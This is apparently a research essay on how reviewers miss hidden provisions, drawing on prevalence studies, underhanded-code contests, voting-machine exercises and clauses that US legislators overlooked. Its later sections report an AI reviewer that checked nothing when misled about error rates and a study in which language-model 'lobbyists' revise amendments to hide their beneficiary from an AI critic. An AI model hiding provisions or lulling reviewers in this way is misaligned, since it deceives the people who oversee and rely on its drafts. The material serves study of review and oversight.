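A test with a hidden provision in every document will probably overstate how well the same reviewers perform on the job. Reviewers who find something in the first few documents learn to expect something in the next, and they keep reading until they find it. In the mammogram study, the detection rate was 88 per cent in the session with many cancers, compared with 70 per cent in the clinic.

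The earlier calculation about warnings used a fixed detection rate of 80 per cent, but reviewers catch a smaller share of hidden provisions when these are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. They may also raise fewer false alarms, so a test with many doctored bills can give misleading estimates of both rates.

Even a perfectly rational reviewer would check less when problems were rare. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a mathematical model of this for people who check AI-written drafts. In the model, a draft contains at most one serious error. The chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Repairing an error takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. If q is the share of drafts with an error, the checker minimises the total expected cost by spending

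V = κ ln(q/q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(c − R).

When q is below q†, the burden of checking outweighs its benefit, so the best choice is to skip it. When q is above q†, the detection rate is 1 − q†/q.

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which makes q† about 0.85 per cent. If half the drafts contained an error, the ideal checker would spend 20 minutes on each and catch 98 per cent of the errors. If 2 per cent did, the checker would spend about four minutes on each and catch 58 per cent. At half a per cent, the checker would not check the drafts at all. The checker's skill and motivation are the same in all three cases, so a test at 50 per cent prevalence would greatly overstate the share of errors caught at 2 per cent.

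Higher stakes would justify more checking, and the harm from a provision that lets an official escape board votes indefinitely could far outweigh ten hours of work. The model is also based on the assumption that the error rate does not depend on how carefully people check. A drafter can break that assumption by submitting honest bills until the panel checks less carefully, then planting a provision in the next one.

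### False threats on airport scanners

Real threats are very rare in airport screening, so airports add false ones. Threat image projection is software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners then see a message telling them that the threat they reported was artificial or that they missed it. The practice makes threats seem less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and gives supervisors a detection rate measured during ordinary work.

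Laboratory evidence suggests this may help. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People stayed more willing to report targets when targets became rare again and they got no feedback.

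The effect at real airports is harder to establish. A screener whose score rises may have become better at finding weapons or just learned what the inserted pictures look like. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of representative threats and enough data on each screener to make the scores reliable. *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, reported that the airport security agency's records of these scores were incomplete.

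Undercover tests check more of the system than projected threats do. ABC News reported in 2015 that US testers had got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, at a time when the agency was already using projected threats. Some testers carried items on their bodies, where practice with bag images offers no help, so the result does not prove the projections useless. But a good score on projected images cannot replace a test of the whole checkpoint.

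A ratifying panel could use the same method by reviewing occasional doctored bills among the real ones. Organisers would have to reveal each planted provision before the vote took effect, and they would need to vary the tricks so that residents did not just learn to check the definitions. Reading a doctored bill takes far longer than looking at a false bag. A panel that sees two or three bills a year may have no practical way to fit in enough doctored ones.

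### An AI reviewer that knew the error rate

Lijo also tested part of his checking model using an AI reviewer, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5.5, in place of a person. The reviewer received short briefs, each with nine financial figures from three companies, and some briefs contained one planted error. It could look up the true figures one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, so a full check was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5 per cent of the briefs contained an error.

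When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in a single jump, whereas his formula predicts a gradual increase. At a 2 per cent error rate, the model checked nothing in about three-quarters of its reviews. At 5 per cent, it checked every line in 54 per cent of them, and at 10 per cent or more it always did. The jump came close to the break-even point that the instructions implied. In its low-effort reviews at 2 per cent, the model often wrote out the cost comparison.

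He then told the model that the error rate was 3 per cent when it was actually 30 per cent, and in 29 of 40 reviews the model made no lookups. Wrong figures survived in 22.5 per cent of the briefs, compared with none when the model knew the true rate. The model corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so all the failures came from lookups it did not make. Adding an instruction to treat the 3 per cent figure as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with it, the model called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

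The experiment tested one AI model with explicit prices in its instructions, and Lijo says it reveals nothing directly about people. It also could not measure detection at low error rates, because none of the briefs in the 2 per cent condition contained an error. Lau and Huang (2010) give a reason to expect people to behave differently. They found that the prevalence effect in visual search depended more on people's past experience of how often targets appeared than on what they expected to see next. If that holds for bills, telling residents that hidden provisions are common may improve detection less than letting them find a few. The danger is more direct with AI reviewers, because a drafter that can persuade a reviewer that its drafts are reliable may avoid a check altogether.

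### Errors that nobody tried to hide

None of the journal experiments used a drafter who was trying to defeat the reviewers. The researchers needed errors that experts would agree were errors, which encouraged them to choose recognisable ones. In the 2017 pilot trial with medical residents, *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, the researchers created ten errors in each manuscript by departing from standard reporting guidelines, so a reviewer who worked through those guidelines would have had a good idea of what was wrong.

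A drafter with something to hide would have no reason to break a rule on a well-known checklist. The definition of "emergency" in the water bill breaks no drafting rule, and the rest of the bill makes it look harmless. The journal researchers also did not rewrite an error whenever a test reader spotted it, as a drafter with a simulated reader could. Such a drafter could start by using the *BMJ* results to avoid flaws like biased randomisation and choose ones that depend on context the reviewers do not know.

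## Underhanded-code contests and planted bugs

Since 2004, programmers have held contests to write programs that look harmless but secretly do damage. Entrants choose their own tricks and want readers to overlook them, so their programs resemble the water bill more closely than the medical manuscripts did. The contests show how people hide things from careful readers, and a few experiments measure how often reviewers find flaws planted in code.

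### Programs that miscount votes

The earliest known contest, *The Obfuscated V contest* (Horn, 2004), was based on the 2004 US presidential election. Entrants had to write a program that appeared to count votes correctly but favoured one of the candidates. The program could miscount at all times, or count correctly until election day, 2 November, and only then start miscounting.

Horn's rules called for running the election-day programs on 1 November to check that they counted correctly. The next day, judges would read every entry and run the one that looked most correct, then the next most convincing, until one miscounted and won. The judges eventually scored the programs on creativity, believability and the accuracy of the count. Accuracy mattered because a total only a few per cent out is less likely to arouse suspicion.

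Horn's contest inspired the Underhanded C Contest, named after the programming language C. Scott Craver of Binghamton University ran it for eight rounds between 2005 and 2015. Its entrants have written programs that miscount votes, skim money from financial transactions and leak information to eavesdroppers. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) gives the scoring rules. Short, readable programs earn more points because flaws are harder to hide in them. Flaws also earn more if the programmer could pass them off as honest mistakes once someone finds them, a quality a drafter would also value in a clause.

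### A detector that passes fake warheads

The 2015 round drew more than 40 entries. Craver designed it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons. In the scenario, two countries have agreed to dismantle their warheads, and inspectors must check that each warhead contains real nuclear material. A full radiation scan would reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so the countries have a computer compare the scan with a reference pattern and show the inspectors only "yes" or "no".

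Entrants wrote the program that makes this comparison. It had to work properly in ordinary use but output "yes" for a fake under unusual conditions that the host country could arrange.

The winner, Linus Åkesson, used the same technical term in two parts of his program, but with a different definition in each. As a result, the second part misread the scan it received from the first. It ignored half of the scan and registered much smaller differences in the rest, so a warhead with most of its nuclear material removed could pass. According to Craver, a reader who missed the mismatch would find nothing suspicious in the remaining code, and the whole program was only about 60 lines long. The water bill similarly separates its definition of "emergency" from the powers that depend on it.

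About a third of the entries that didn't win used the same trick of exploiting calculations that have no defined answer, such as zero divided by zero. Most of these didn't reach the shortlist. Some needed the host country to tamper with the data directly, and some needed contrived conditions. Others left out a routine check for division by zero, and an experienced programmer would notice at once that it was missing.

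Some entrants dealt with that last problem by adding a check that did not work. A reviewer who looks for the safeguard will find one and may not test whether it works. The board vote on page 31 could reassure the residents in the same way. Craver also marked down needless complexity. He found one entry somewhat suspicious because it copied the data into an elaborate structure when a simple loop would have worked.

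The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which sponsored the contest, treated it as a warning about real inspections. *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* reported that no standards existed for writing and reviewing the code used to verify arms control. A vice president of the organization said that a program like Åkesson's could let states take credit for disarmament without disarming.

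### Why the contests give no detection rate

Craver told entrants to explain their tricks in a separate file, so that the judges could first read each program without knowing the trick. The judges could have recorded how many tricks they found before opening that file, but the published results contain no such count.

Even that count would probably have overstated what ordinary reviewers catch, because the judges knew that every entry was malicious. They also had no honest programs to review, so they could not raise false alarms.

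Publishing only some entries creates a bias in the other direction. The Underhanded C website shows only winners, runners-up and a few other entries, and typical entries are presumably easier to catch. In *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit research organisation, Wheeler (2020) says he had requested the full set but not yet received it.

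Horn's contest published every program its judges scored, but the judges did not score every entry. Wheeler had entered several programs, and the judges kept only his first and easiest in each category. No one knows the net effect of these biases. One program that gets past a careful reader proves that such hiding is possible, but calculating a detection rate requires counting every attempt, including the clumsy ones.

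### Five simple checks on 40 programs

Wheeler wanted to know whether simple precautions could stop underhanded code. He collected examples from contests in C, JavaScript, cryptography and Solidity, a language for contracts that run on a blockchain. He also included online puzzles and a real attack from 2003, when someone tried to slip a one-character change into Linux. A contest for Rust had published no entries.

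Wheeler then examined 40 programs from Horn's contest in detail. Five kinds of trick accounted for 25 of them, and many exploited mistakes that programmers often make by accident. The last column of the table lists possible similar tricks in legislation, but these are only analogies, and he did not study legal texts.

| Trick in the code | Programs | A similar trick in a bill |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing an instruction that replaces one piece of text with another | 9 | A definition that gives an ordinary word an unusual meaning |
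| Confusing letters with digits, such as "l" with "1" | 7 | Two defined terms with nearly identical names |
| Reading or writing outside the memory set aside for some data | 5 | No obvious equivalent |
| Disguising working code as a comment | 2 | A binding rule in what looks like an explanatory note |
| Confusing the symbol that sets a value with the one that compares values | 2 | "May" in place of "must" |

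Wheeler chose five countermeasures. He would run each program with a tool that detects misuse of memory, and allow the text-replacement instruction only when there was no alternative. He would ban names that contain easily confused letters, and use colouring and automatic reformatting to expose code hidden in comments. He would also turn on many warnings in the compiler, the software that translates code into a form the computer can run.

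At least one of these measures caught 30 of the 40 programs. The compiler should have caught another but missed it because of a compiler bug. Wheeler judged that six of the remaining nine would look suspicious to a human reviewer and that three would not.

The three programs that Wheeler's checks did not cover scored 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7 out of 10, while the four top-scoring programs, all of which the checks covered, scored between 6.7 and 7.3. One of the three tested twice for a lower-case "n" and never for a capital "N", so it failed to credit one candidate's votes. This looks like a typing mistake, and it scored poorly in a contest that rewarded creativity. A drafter who wants a clause to pass doesn't need to be creative, so the cleverest entries may be a poor guide to what a panel will face.

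The result of 30 out of 40 is probably optimistic, because Wheeler chose his checks after seeing the programs and inferred what the memory tool would catch without running it on every program. He defends this by saying he only wanted to show that simple checks can often work, and the result does show that. However, he had no comparable set of honest programs for measuring false alarms. The compiler raised many warnings about unrelated mistakes, which he rightly did not count as detections, but a reviewer would still have to sort through them.

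The entrants also had no reason to prepare for checks that Wheeler would choose 16 years later. A drafter could test drafts against any checks that are public, so Wheeler recommends keeping the details of some secret. He also argues that checks needn't be perfect, because an attacker must write something that does the wrong thing while appearing to do the right one. Each check leaves fewer ways to do both, and the risk of exposure may deter the attempt. Checks also free human reviewers to concentrate on what the code actually does.

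Reviewers may need specialist knowledge to catch planted flaws. Many winners of the cryptography contest exploited highly technical weaknesses in the cryptographic methods, which general checks on the code would not reveal. Wheeler concluded that specialists must review such software in depth. Similarly, a panel may need a procurement lawyer to recognise a bad procurement clause that is neatly drafted.

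Wheeler also found errors in the contest's answer key. For four programs, the published explanation was wrong or misleading, or the attack it described was missing from the code. In one case the organisers blamed a letter that looked like a zero, but the program miscounted mainly because of a faulty calculation elsewhere. Another published program contained no attack, so he left it out of the 40. The organisers knew the entries were supposed to contain tricks and had read them closely, yet they still misidentified some of the tricks. In a hidden-provision test, someone other than the drafter should check that each planted provision is there and does what the answer key claims.

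Programmers write comments in code to explain it to human readers, and the computer ignores them. Wheeler quotes the announcement of a JavaScript contest's winner, in which the writer says he found it easier to skip code with a good comment above it. This is one reviewer's remark about his own habits, and nobody measured the effect. But it suggests why a drafter might take care over the explanation of a clause as well as the clause itself. The phrase "time-limited emergency powers" in the water bill's summary could make the residents less inclined to check the definitions.

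### Students who planted flaws and hunted for them

An exercise at Rice University came closer to measuring a detection rate. Students in a graduate computer security course worked in pairs on Hack-a-Vote, a simplified electronic voting machine with about 2,000 lines of code. Each pair spent two weeks playing corrupt developers paid to rig an election without getting caught. Each pair then had a week to find the flaws in two other pairs' doctored machines.

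The students hid their bugs from testers as well as from people reading the code. One pair made the machine cheat only on voting terminals numbered above two, because they assumed testers would use no more than two. Another made it cheat only after voters had cast a certain number of votes. A third changed how the machine compared candidates' names, so that if one candidate's full name was also the beginning of another's, one of them received both candidates' votes and the other was missing from the results.

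Two pairs inspected each machine. Only one flaw escaped both pairs, a start-up option that cut a terminal's connection to the console that authorised voters. Both pairs found the same two-thirds or so of the flaws, which implies that a single pair caught roughly 80 per cent. Students sometimes noticed suspicious code but did not work out what it did. This happened with the change to candidates' names, although a bug in the trick may have made it harder to analyse.

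Eighty per cent is much better than the one-third of major errors that medical reviewers typically found, but the students had several advantages. They knew somebody had tampered with the machine, and they had worked with the original code and could remember parts of it. The program was also short, clean and well commented. On the other hand, they were not professional auditors and had other work that week. Every machine was doctored, so the exercise could not measure how often reviewers would raise a false alarm about a clean one.

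Malicious code could be much harder to find in longer programs. The code for one real voting machine ran to more than 50,000 lines. An employee of a company that had independently reviewed it estimated a 99.9 per cent chance that malicious code hidden there would escape detection. This was an expert's guess rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the students' success may be weak evidence of how well reviewers would do with longer documents.

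### What reviewers know in advance

Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner gave their reviewers even more help. Yee had designed his voting software, Pvote, to be easy to review, and the two planted a bug in it to find out how well code review works. Wagner describes the set-up in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013). The reviewers knew that at least one bug was in a marked region of 100 lines. They also had an explanation of the design and a detailed written argument that the original software was secure.

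Yee and Wagner told the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, they promised to answer truthfully any factual question that reviewers could in principle check themselves, such as what a line does when it runs. A ratifying panel could use a similar rule when it questions a drafter. The residents could rely on the answer to "Where else does the bill use this definition?", because someone could check it, but they should not rely on the answer to "Is this definition safe?"

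Wagner's post invites readers to look for the bug themselves and gives no detection rate. Even if it had, the rate would have measured something narrower than ordinary review, because the reviewers already knew roughly where to look. The equivalent for the water bill would be telling the residents that one of the definitions on page 3 is a trap.

In another controlled study, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) asked developers to find vulnerable code injected into Anchor CMS, a web application. A later paper reposted on HackerNoon discusses it alongside studies of comments reviewers left on real software, and concludes that developers can identify certain security problems but that code review is relatively ineffective at finding them overall.

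Reviewers may miss security flaws partly because they are looking for something else. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers what they focus on when they review code, only nine mentioned security, although 105 worked on software where security mattered. Once the researchers raised the subject, 111 said that they always considered it. The Daily Swig's *The road to DevSecOps isn’t always the smoothest* reports that the survey covered 182 developers, so the nine were about 5 per cent of respondents and the 111 about 61 per cent. Some of the 111 may check security routinely and not think to mention it, while others may have given the answer that sounded responsible. Braz and Bacchelli suggest that developers check security less often than they report.

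A direct warning can improve detection. In an earlier experiment, developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, a common weakness that attackers exploit. Many who missed the vulnerability found it after the experimenters told them it was there, but 60 participants still could not. Those who found it after the warning had missed it largely through inattention, which a reminder can fix. The other 60 needed something more, such as training or an example of an attack. Developers in the experiment did find the vulnerability more easily when they could see an attack scenario.

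The warning also gave reviewers information they seldom have in everyday work, when nobody can tell them that a particular document contains a particular flaw. In the "hypocrite commits" study, for instance, the Linux maintainers who received deliberately flawed changes had no warning. A test that warns one panel should therefore include another that gets no warning, or only a general reminder that drafters sometimes hide things.

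Wheeler noticed that he found tricks more easily as he worked through the 40 programs, and he thinks training on such samples could greatly improve detection. He concedes that the programs were sorted from hardest to easiest, which could explain the improvement by itself.

### Running a program and reading a law

Reviewers of code can run it before they approve it. Wheeler notes that good tests would expose all the programs in Horn's contest that always cheated, however innocent they looked. Even without understanding the code, a reviewer can see that a program reports 90 votes when voters cast 100. Experimenters can also run a doctored program to confirm that a planted flaw works. AI control evaluations, which test whether monitors catch sabotage by an AI system, have the same advantages when they use programming tasks.

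Testing can miss a planted bug when the programmer knows what the testers will do. The election-day programs were meant to pass on 1 November and cheat on 2 November. Yee and Wagner chose their bug because it would pass the usual test, in which officials cast a few votes for each candidate and check the totals. But a drafter who evades a predictable test has to do extra work and may leave more for a reader to notice.

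A computer can try thousands of unusual inputs on a program without anyone having to think of each one, but nobody can run most statutes in advance. Tax and benefit rules are a partial exception, since officials can calculate what sample households would pay or receive. For the water bill, the residents can only work through imaginary cases, such as when the administrator's powers would lapse if a drought ended in June. They would find a reassuring answer on page 31. They would discover the problem only if they also supposed that the administrator certifies that the drought may recur, and they are unlikely to think of that unless they already understand page 3.

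The effect of a law also depends on how people interpret it. A court might refuse to let an administrator declare emergencies for ever, which gives the public some protection that users of faulty software lack, because a computer carries out instructions exactly as written. This also makes an answer key for a bill less certain, since lawyers may disagree about what the planted definition would do.

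Comparing a text with its earlier version is a software method that carries over better to legislation. The Rice students and the readers of Wagner's post could not compare the doctored code with the original, because that would have shown them where to look. Legislators can make this comparison when a bill amends an existing law, and it will reveal every change in the wording, including deletions, though they would still have to work out what each change does. An entirely new bill has no earlier version to compare it with.

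A record of who changed what can help reviewers reject a planted change even when nobody understands it. The 2003 attack on Linux failed because the altered line had not gone through the project's normal channels, which gave the developers grounds to reject it before anyone analysed it. A legislature that logged the author and date of every clause could stop an insertion that bypassed its procedures. The log would not protect the residents from the definition on page 3, because the water authority's own drafter put it there openly.

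## Provisions that legislators missed

Several times in 2025 and 2026, members of the US Congress approved a provision and then said they had not known about it. Nobody planted these provisions as a test, and it is often unclear whether anyone meant to hide them. But these cases resemble ratification more closely than the contract and journal experiments do, because the bills were long, the deadlines were real and the votes were binding.

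### Three clauses in the 2025 budget act

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, first passed the House of Representatives on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. According to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025), the final text reached the floor at 10:40 the night before. Members had eight hours to read its 1,037 pages, less than half a minute per page.

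Two Republicans who voted for the bill soon said they would have voted differently if they had known everything in it. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had not known it would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Mike Flood of Nebraska said he had not known it would limit judges' power to hold people in contempt for disobeying court orders. The bill passed by one vote, so either of them could have defeated that version, although party leaders might have dropped the clause or found another vote.

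The short deadline doesn't fully explain why legislators missed these provisions. A committee had approved the contempt clause three weeks before the vote. On 20 May, 21 House Democrats wrote to the Speaker asking him to remove it, according to QNotes Carolinas. The Campaign Legal Center objected to the AI clause in the week of the vote, in *CLC's Trevor Potter Urges Congress to Reject Problematic Provisions in Budget Reconciliation*, and Brendan Boyle, a Democrat, says he raised it during the debate. These warnings came from opponents of the bill, and they either never reached Greene and Flood or made no impression on them. A review panel whose members have already taken sides could likewise fail to act on a correct warning.

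Even a member who read the contempt clause might not have understood it. It required people who sue the government to post a bond, a sum of money held as security, before a court could use its contempt power to enforce an order in their favour. Judges do not require a bond in most such cases, and the clause also applied to existing orders. Campaign Legal Center's *These Hidden Provisions in the Budget Bill Undermine Our Democracy* says that it would have made thousands of those orders unenforceable through contempt at once. The bill did not explain how courts usually treat bonds, and a reader who did not already know could have mistaken the clause for a minor rule about court fees.

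The Senate removed both clauses before the bill became law. It voted 99 to 1 to strike the AI clause. It dropped the contempt clause because its parliamentarian, who advises on Senate rules, found that the clause did not belong in a budget bill. The Campaign Legal Center gives its own advocacy much of the credit, but this claim is hard to check. The New York Times had reported weeks earlier that both clauses might break the budget rules, so the contempt clause could have failed without any campaign.

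The third clause appeared only in the Senate's version. Gamblers could previously deduct all their losses from their winnings for income tax, but the new law let them deduct only 90 per cent. Someone who won $100,000 and lost $100,000 would therefore owe tax on $10,000 despite breaking even. CT Mirror (2025) reports that the Senate Finance Committee's chair published the text on 16 June, 15 days before the Senate voted. A professional poker player attacked the clause on social media a few days before final passage.

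Many Republican senators nevertheless told reporters after the vote that they had not known about the clause, according to Deseret News (2025). MS NOW names three members of the Finance Committee itself who could not say where it came from. One of them, Thom Tillis, had voted against the bill. He said he had not looked for other objections because he was so focused on its cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

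The gambling clause may not have been hidden deliberately. KTVZ cites congressional sources and industry officials who considered it a by-product of the budget procedure rather than an attempt to target gamblers. A few people must have understood it before the vote, since Axios' *Gamblers full of "rage" over Trump's "big, beautiful bill" tax changes* (2025) mentions reports of failed negotiations to soften it. A July attempt to reverse the cap was blocked in the Senate.

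The two House clauses were open to scrutiny for another 40 days before the Senate voted. The gambling clause reached the House as part of a finished Senate bill, which the House passed two days later. Three clauses are too few to establish a pattern, but a drafter who can choose when to add a provision has an obvious reason to add it late.

### A clause the House found and passed

In November 2025, after the federal government had been partly shut for about 40 days, the Senate passed a funding package to reopen it. The House could amend the package, but any change would send it back to the Senate and prolong the shutdown, so the House's choice was close to that of a ratifying panel.

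The package's 64-page section on funding Congress ended with a clause that let senators sue the government for at least $500,000 per violation if investigators obtained their phone records or other data without telling them. Bloomberg Government noted that the text did not name any investigation, but it applied back to 1 January 2022. It therefore covered the records of several Republican senators obtained for Jack Smith's investigation of efforts to overturn the 2020 election. A reader who did not know why the date mattered could have taken the clause for a general privacy protection.

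Fox News reported that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, inserted the clause and that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, approved it. Few others seem to have known about it. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee responsible for that part of the package, said nobody had consulted him. Dan Sullivan, one of the senators who stood to benefit, learned of it when he and his staff read the bill.

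Lerman reports in *Senate payouts unnerve some in House GOP ahead of shutdown vote* that Austin Scott, a Georgia Republican, heard about the clause on Monday 10 November and had "a hard night". By Tuesday evening, members of both parties were criticising it at a meeting of the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate. Tom Cole, the Republican in charge of the House's spending bills, said he had not known about the clause.

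The committee's Republicans still voted down an amendment to remove it. On Wednesday, the full House voted 216 to 213 to block a last attempt to remove it, as recorded in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of Senate Amendment to H.R. 5371* (2025). The House then passed the package. Scott agreed the clause should go, but said removing it would put Congress back where it had been 40 days earlier. Jim McGovern, a Democrat, replied that this was just what whoever wrote the clause had hoped members would say. He argued that the Senate had finished the package in less than two days and could delete one section just as fast. At least one Republican, Greg Steube, voted against the package because of the clause.

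A week later the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal the clause in a standalone vote, according to Adams (2025), in *House Votes to Put Arctic Frost Lawsuit Provision on Ice*. The contrast suggests that members had accepted the clause for the sake of the rest of the package, but the two votes also differed in other ways. The first was a procedural vote, on which members usually follow their party. Members risked very little in the second, because it delayed nothing and the Senate seemed unlikely to act on it.

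The Senate did not act on the repeal. Lindsey Graham, who planned to sue, blocked a quick vote, and Thune offered instead to make senators hand any damages to the Treasury. On 22 January 2026, the House attached the repeal to another funding package, according to CBS News' *House amends funding package to repeal law allowing senators to sue*. With a deadline near and the House about to leave for a week, the Senate had to accept the repeal or risk a shutdown. Graham held up the package for about a day, then gave way in return for promised votes on two other bills, one of them on access to lawmakers' phone records (Roll Call, 2026). The repeal became law on 3 February, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich’s Repeal of the ‘Arctic Frost’ Provision Signed into Law* (2026).

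The House had therefore found the clause before it voted, and more reading time or better lawyers would not have changed the result. The repeal took less than three months, but it required a second must-pass bill and a nearly unanimous House. Residents who had approved the water bill might have no similar chance at a repeal, particularly if their panel dissolved after the vote.

### Sponsors who kept quiet

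In January 2026, Congress approved a measure known as the PROVE IT Act, which directs the government to compare the carbon emissions of American manufacturing with those of other countries. Some conservatives feared that the study would lead to a carbon tax, and the measure had little chance of passing on its own. Davidson and Brugger (2026), in *How Congress came to approve a long-shot carbon trade bill*, describe how it became one paragraph in the report accompanying a package of three spending bills. Its approval surprised even longtime supporters.

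The sponsor, Republican senator Kevin Cramer, said it had taken "tremendous discipline" to stay quiet about the measure. This is unusually good evidence that a sponsor wanted to avoid attention, since people who slip something into a bill seldom describe how they did it. Cramer also argued that anyone could have seen the measure, because the language had appeared in many earlier versions of the energy department's funding legislation. Both can be true. A legislator who read only the bills would have missed the measure, because it was in the accompanying report. The answer key for a hidden-provision test should therefore cover every document that takes effect with the bill, and reviewers should receive all of them.

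The sponsor of Porto Alegre's 2023 ordinance on stolen water meters concealed that ChatGPT had written it, but hid nothing in the text, which the councillors could read in full. Even the most careful reading might not have revealed the author, though asking the sponsor could have. The vote shows that legislators can pass an AI-written law without realising who drafted it. It doesn't show whether they would have noticed a harmful clause, or whether they would have read more carefully if they had known.

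### Fine print that opponents had already found

A provision that was not hidden before a vote can also look hidden afterward. On 3 December 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a nearly 500-page law that speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Raw Story's *Fine print in bill headed to Trump’s desk* (2026) drew attention to a clause that limits a future president's power to revoke those permits. KUNC's *New federal permitting law will have environmental consequences in Colorado* (2026) quotes a lawyer at Earthjustice, an environmental group, who says the clause would protect even permits that the government granted unlawfully.

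The bill does contain the clause, but opponents had been attacking it for weeks, so members who followed the public debate had ample opportunity to know it was there. In early October, about two months before the bill became law, Heatmap's *What a President Can and Can’t Do Under the Senate Permitting Bill* (2026) examined its effect on presidential power. Texas Public Radio's *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (2026) described the dispute over "forever permits" before the House voted. Critics were right to complain about the procedure, because the Senate held no hearings on the bill. Some legislators may also have misjudged what the clause would do, since legal experts called parts of the language unclear.

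### Sorting the cases

Most of these provisions fit one of the four ways of escaping notice, though the evidence is seldom good enough to be sure.

| Provision | How it probably got through | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on state AI laws | Greene did not read it | Opponents had raised it in debate |
| Limit on contempt powers | Flood did not read it or did not understand it | His remarks fit either explanation |
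| Cap on gambling-loss deductions | Many senators did not read it | Not knowing who wrote a clause differs from not knowing it exists |
| Senators' right to sue | Some senators did not read it; the House saw it and accepted it | Some House members supported part of its purpose |
| Carbon study | It was outside the text of the bills | Earlier versions had contained it |
| Limit on revoking permits | Members saw it and accepted it | Its legal effect is disputed |
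| AI authorship in Porto Alegre | The sponsor did not disclose it | Nothing harmful was hidden |

None of the cases is clearly a misunderstanding, but misunderstandings may still be common. It is more embarrassing for a politician to admit misunderstanding a clause than to admit not reading it, which can be blamed on the bill's length. Reporters also tend to ask members whether they knew about a provision, and seldom ask them to explain what it does. The follow-up questions proposed for the water-authority panel would distinguish failing to read a provision from misunderstanding it.

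### Provisions nobody has found

These cases cannot give a detection rate, because the provisions that became news had victims or opponents with a reason to complain. Professional gamblers noticed a tax that threatened their livelihood, and House members resented a payment available only to senators. The definition of "emergency" in the water bill would harm nobody until an administrator used it, so it could go unnoticed for years.

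News coverage also leaves out some successes, because staff may catch a bad clause and have it removed before anyone outside the negotiations hears of it. MS NOW mentions a surprise tax on renewable-energy projects that Republican senators took out of the budget bill at the last moment, but less prominent corrections may go unreported. The known cases therefore omit both the best-hidden provisions and many that reviewers caught easily.

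Researchers could estimate how many provisions were missed by having two teams search the same law separately, as two pairs of students searched each voting machine at Rice. If each team found ten surprising provisions and five were on both lists, each team would have found about half of the total. The law would then contain about 20, of which the teams together had found 15. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find the same conspicuous provisions.

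Members' accounts are also weak evidence of what they knew. The New York Times called the size of a bill a "politically expedient excuse" for supporting unpopular provisions, and Flood made his admission to constituents who were booing him. Claims of ignorance are more believable when people on opposing sides make them, as they did about the senators' clause, or when the admission hurts the person making it. Opponents of a provision have an incentive to call it hidden when it was merely unpopular. About five weeks after a House committee approved the contempt clause, a senator described it as "buried deep" in the bill (Congressional Record, 2025).

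There is no comparison group either, since no second House voted on the same budget bill without the AI clause. Nobody can therefore check Greene's statement that she would have voted no. Members of Congress also have staff, party leaders and reporters to alert them, which a panel of twelve residents would lack. But the residents would have only one 40-page bill to read and no party to obey, so it is unclear whether they would miss more or less than Congress does.

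## Tests with AI drafters

Outsiders can only guess what the drafters of the 2025 budget clauses intended. When an AI system drafts the text in an experiment, the experimenters choose the system's hidden aim and keep every draft. They can also collect thousands of drafts, which would cost far too much if lawyers wrote them.

### An AI lobbyist and an AI critic

In *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2025), one language model, the "lobbyist", wrote amendments to real US bills to favour a particular company. A second model, the "critic", tried to identify the company. An earlier version of the study appeared in 2024 as *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*.

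John Nay, one of the study's authors, had already tested language models as lobbyists. Stanford Law School's *Large Language Models as Lobbyists* (2023) describes that test, which gave a model a series of lobbying tasks to find out how close AI lobbyists were to being a real concern. In the essay that the Berkman Klein Center publicised in 2023, Sanders and Schneier had imagined a system in which a drafter tests its wording on a simulated reader. The later study built part of that system by adding concealment and an opponent to the earlier test.

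The experiment used 4,439 pairs, each a bill and a company it might affect. The lobbyist read the bill and a description of the company, planned a benefit for the company, and wrote an amendment to deliver that benefit without revealing who would get it. The critic then received the amendment and descriptions of 4 to 12 companies, including the real beneficiary. It compared the companies two at a time, and the researchers used these comparisons to rank them. The critic succeeded if the real beneficiary ranked first.

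The lobbyist then got feedback on the critic's verdict and rewrote the amendment, producing up to three drafts in total. A language model also judged whether each draft would still produce the planned benefit, which measures retained effect. In the water-authority example, the lobbyist might work for one emergency contractor, and the critic would have to pick that contractor from a list after reading the definition on page 3.

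The study used six models from the Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. In the main runs, the same model played both lobbyist and critic.

### How much revision helped

The critics identified the beneficiary in 43 to 84 per cent of first drafts, depending on the model. Revision lowered these rates by 14 to 42 percentage points. The table gives the results for four of the models.

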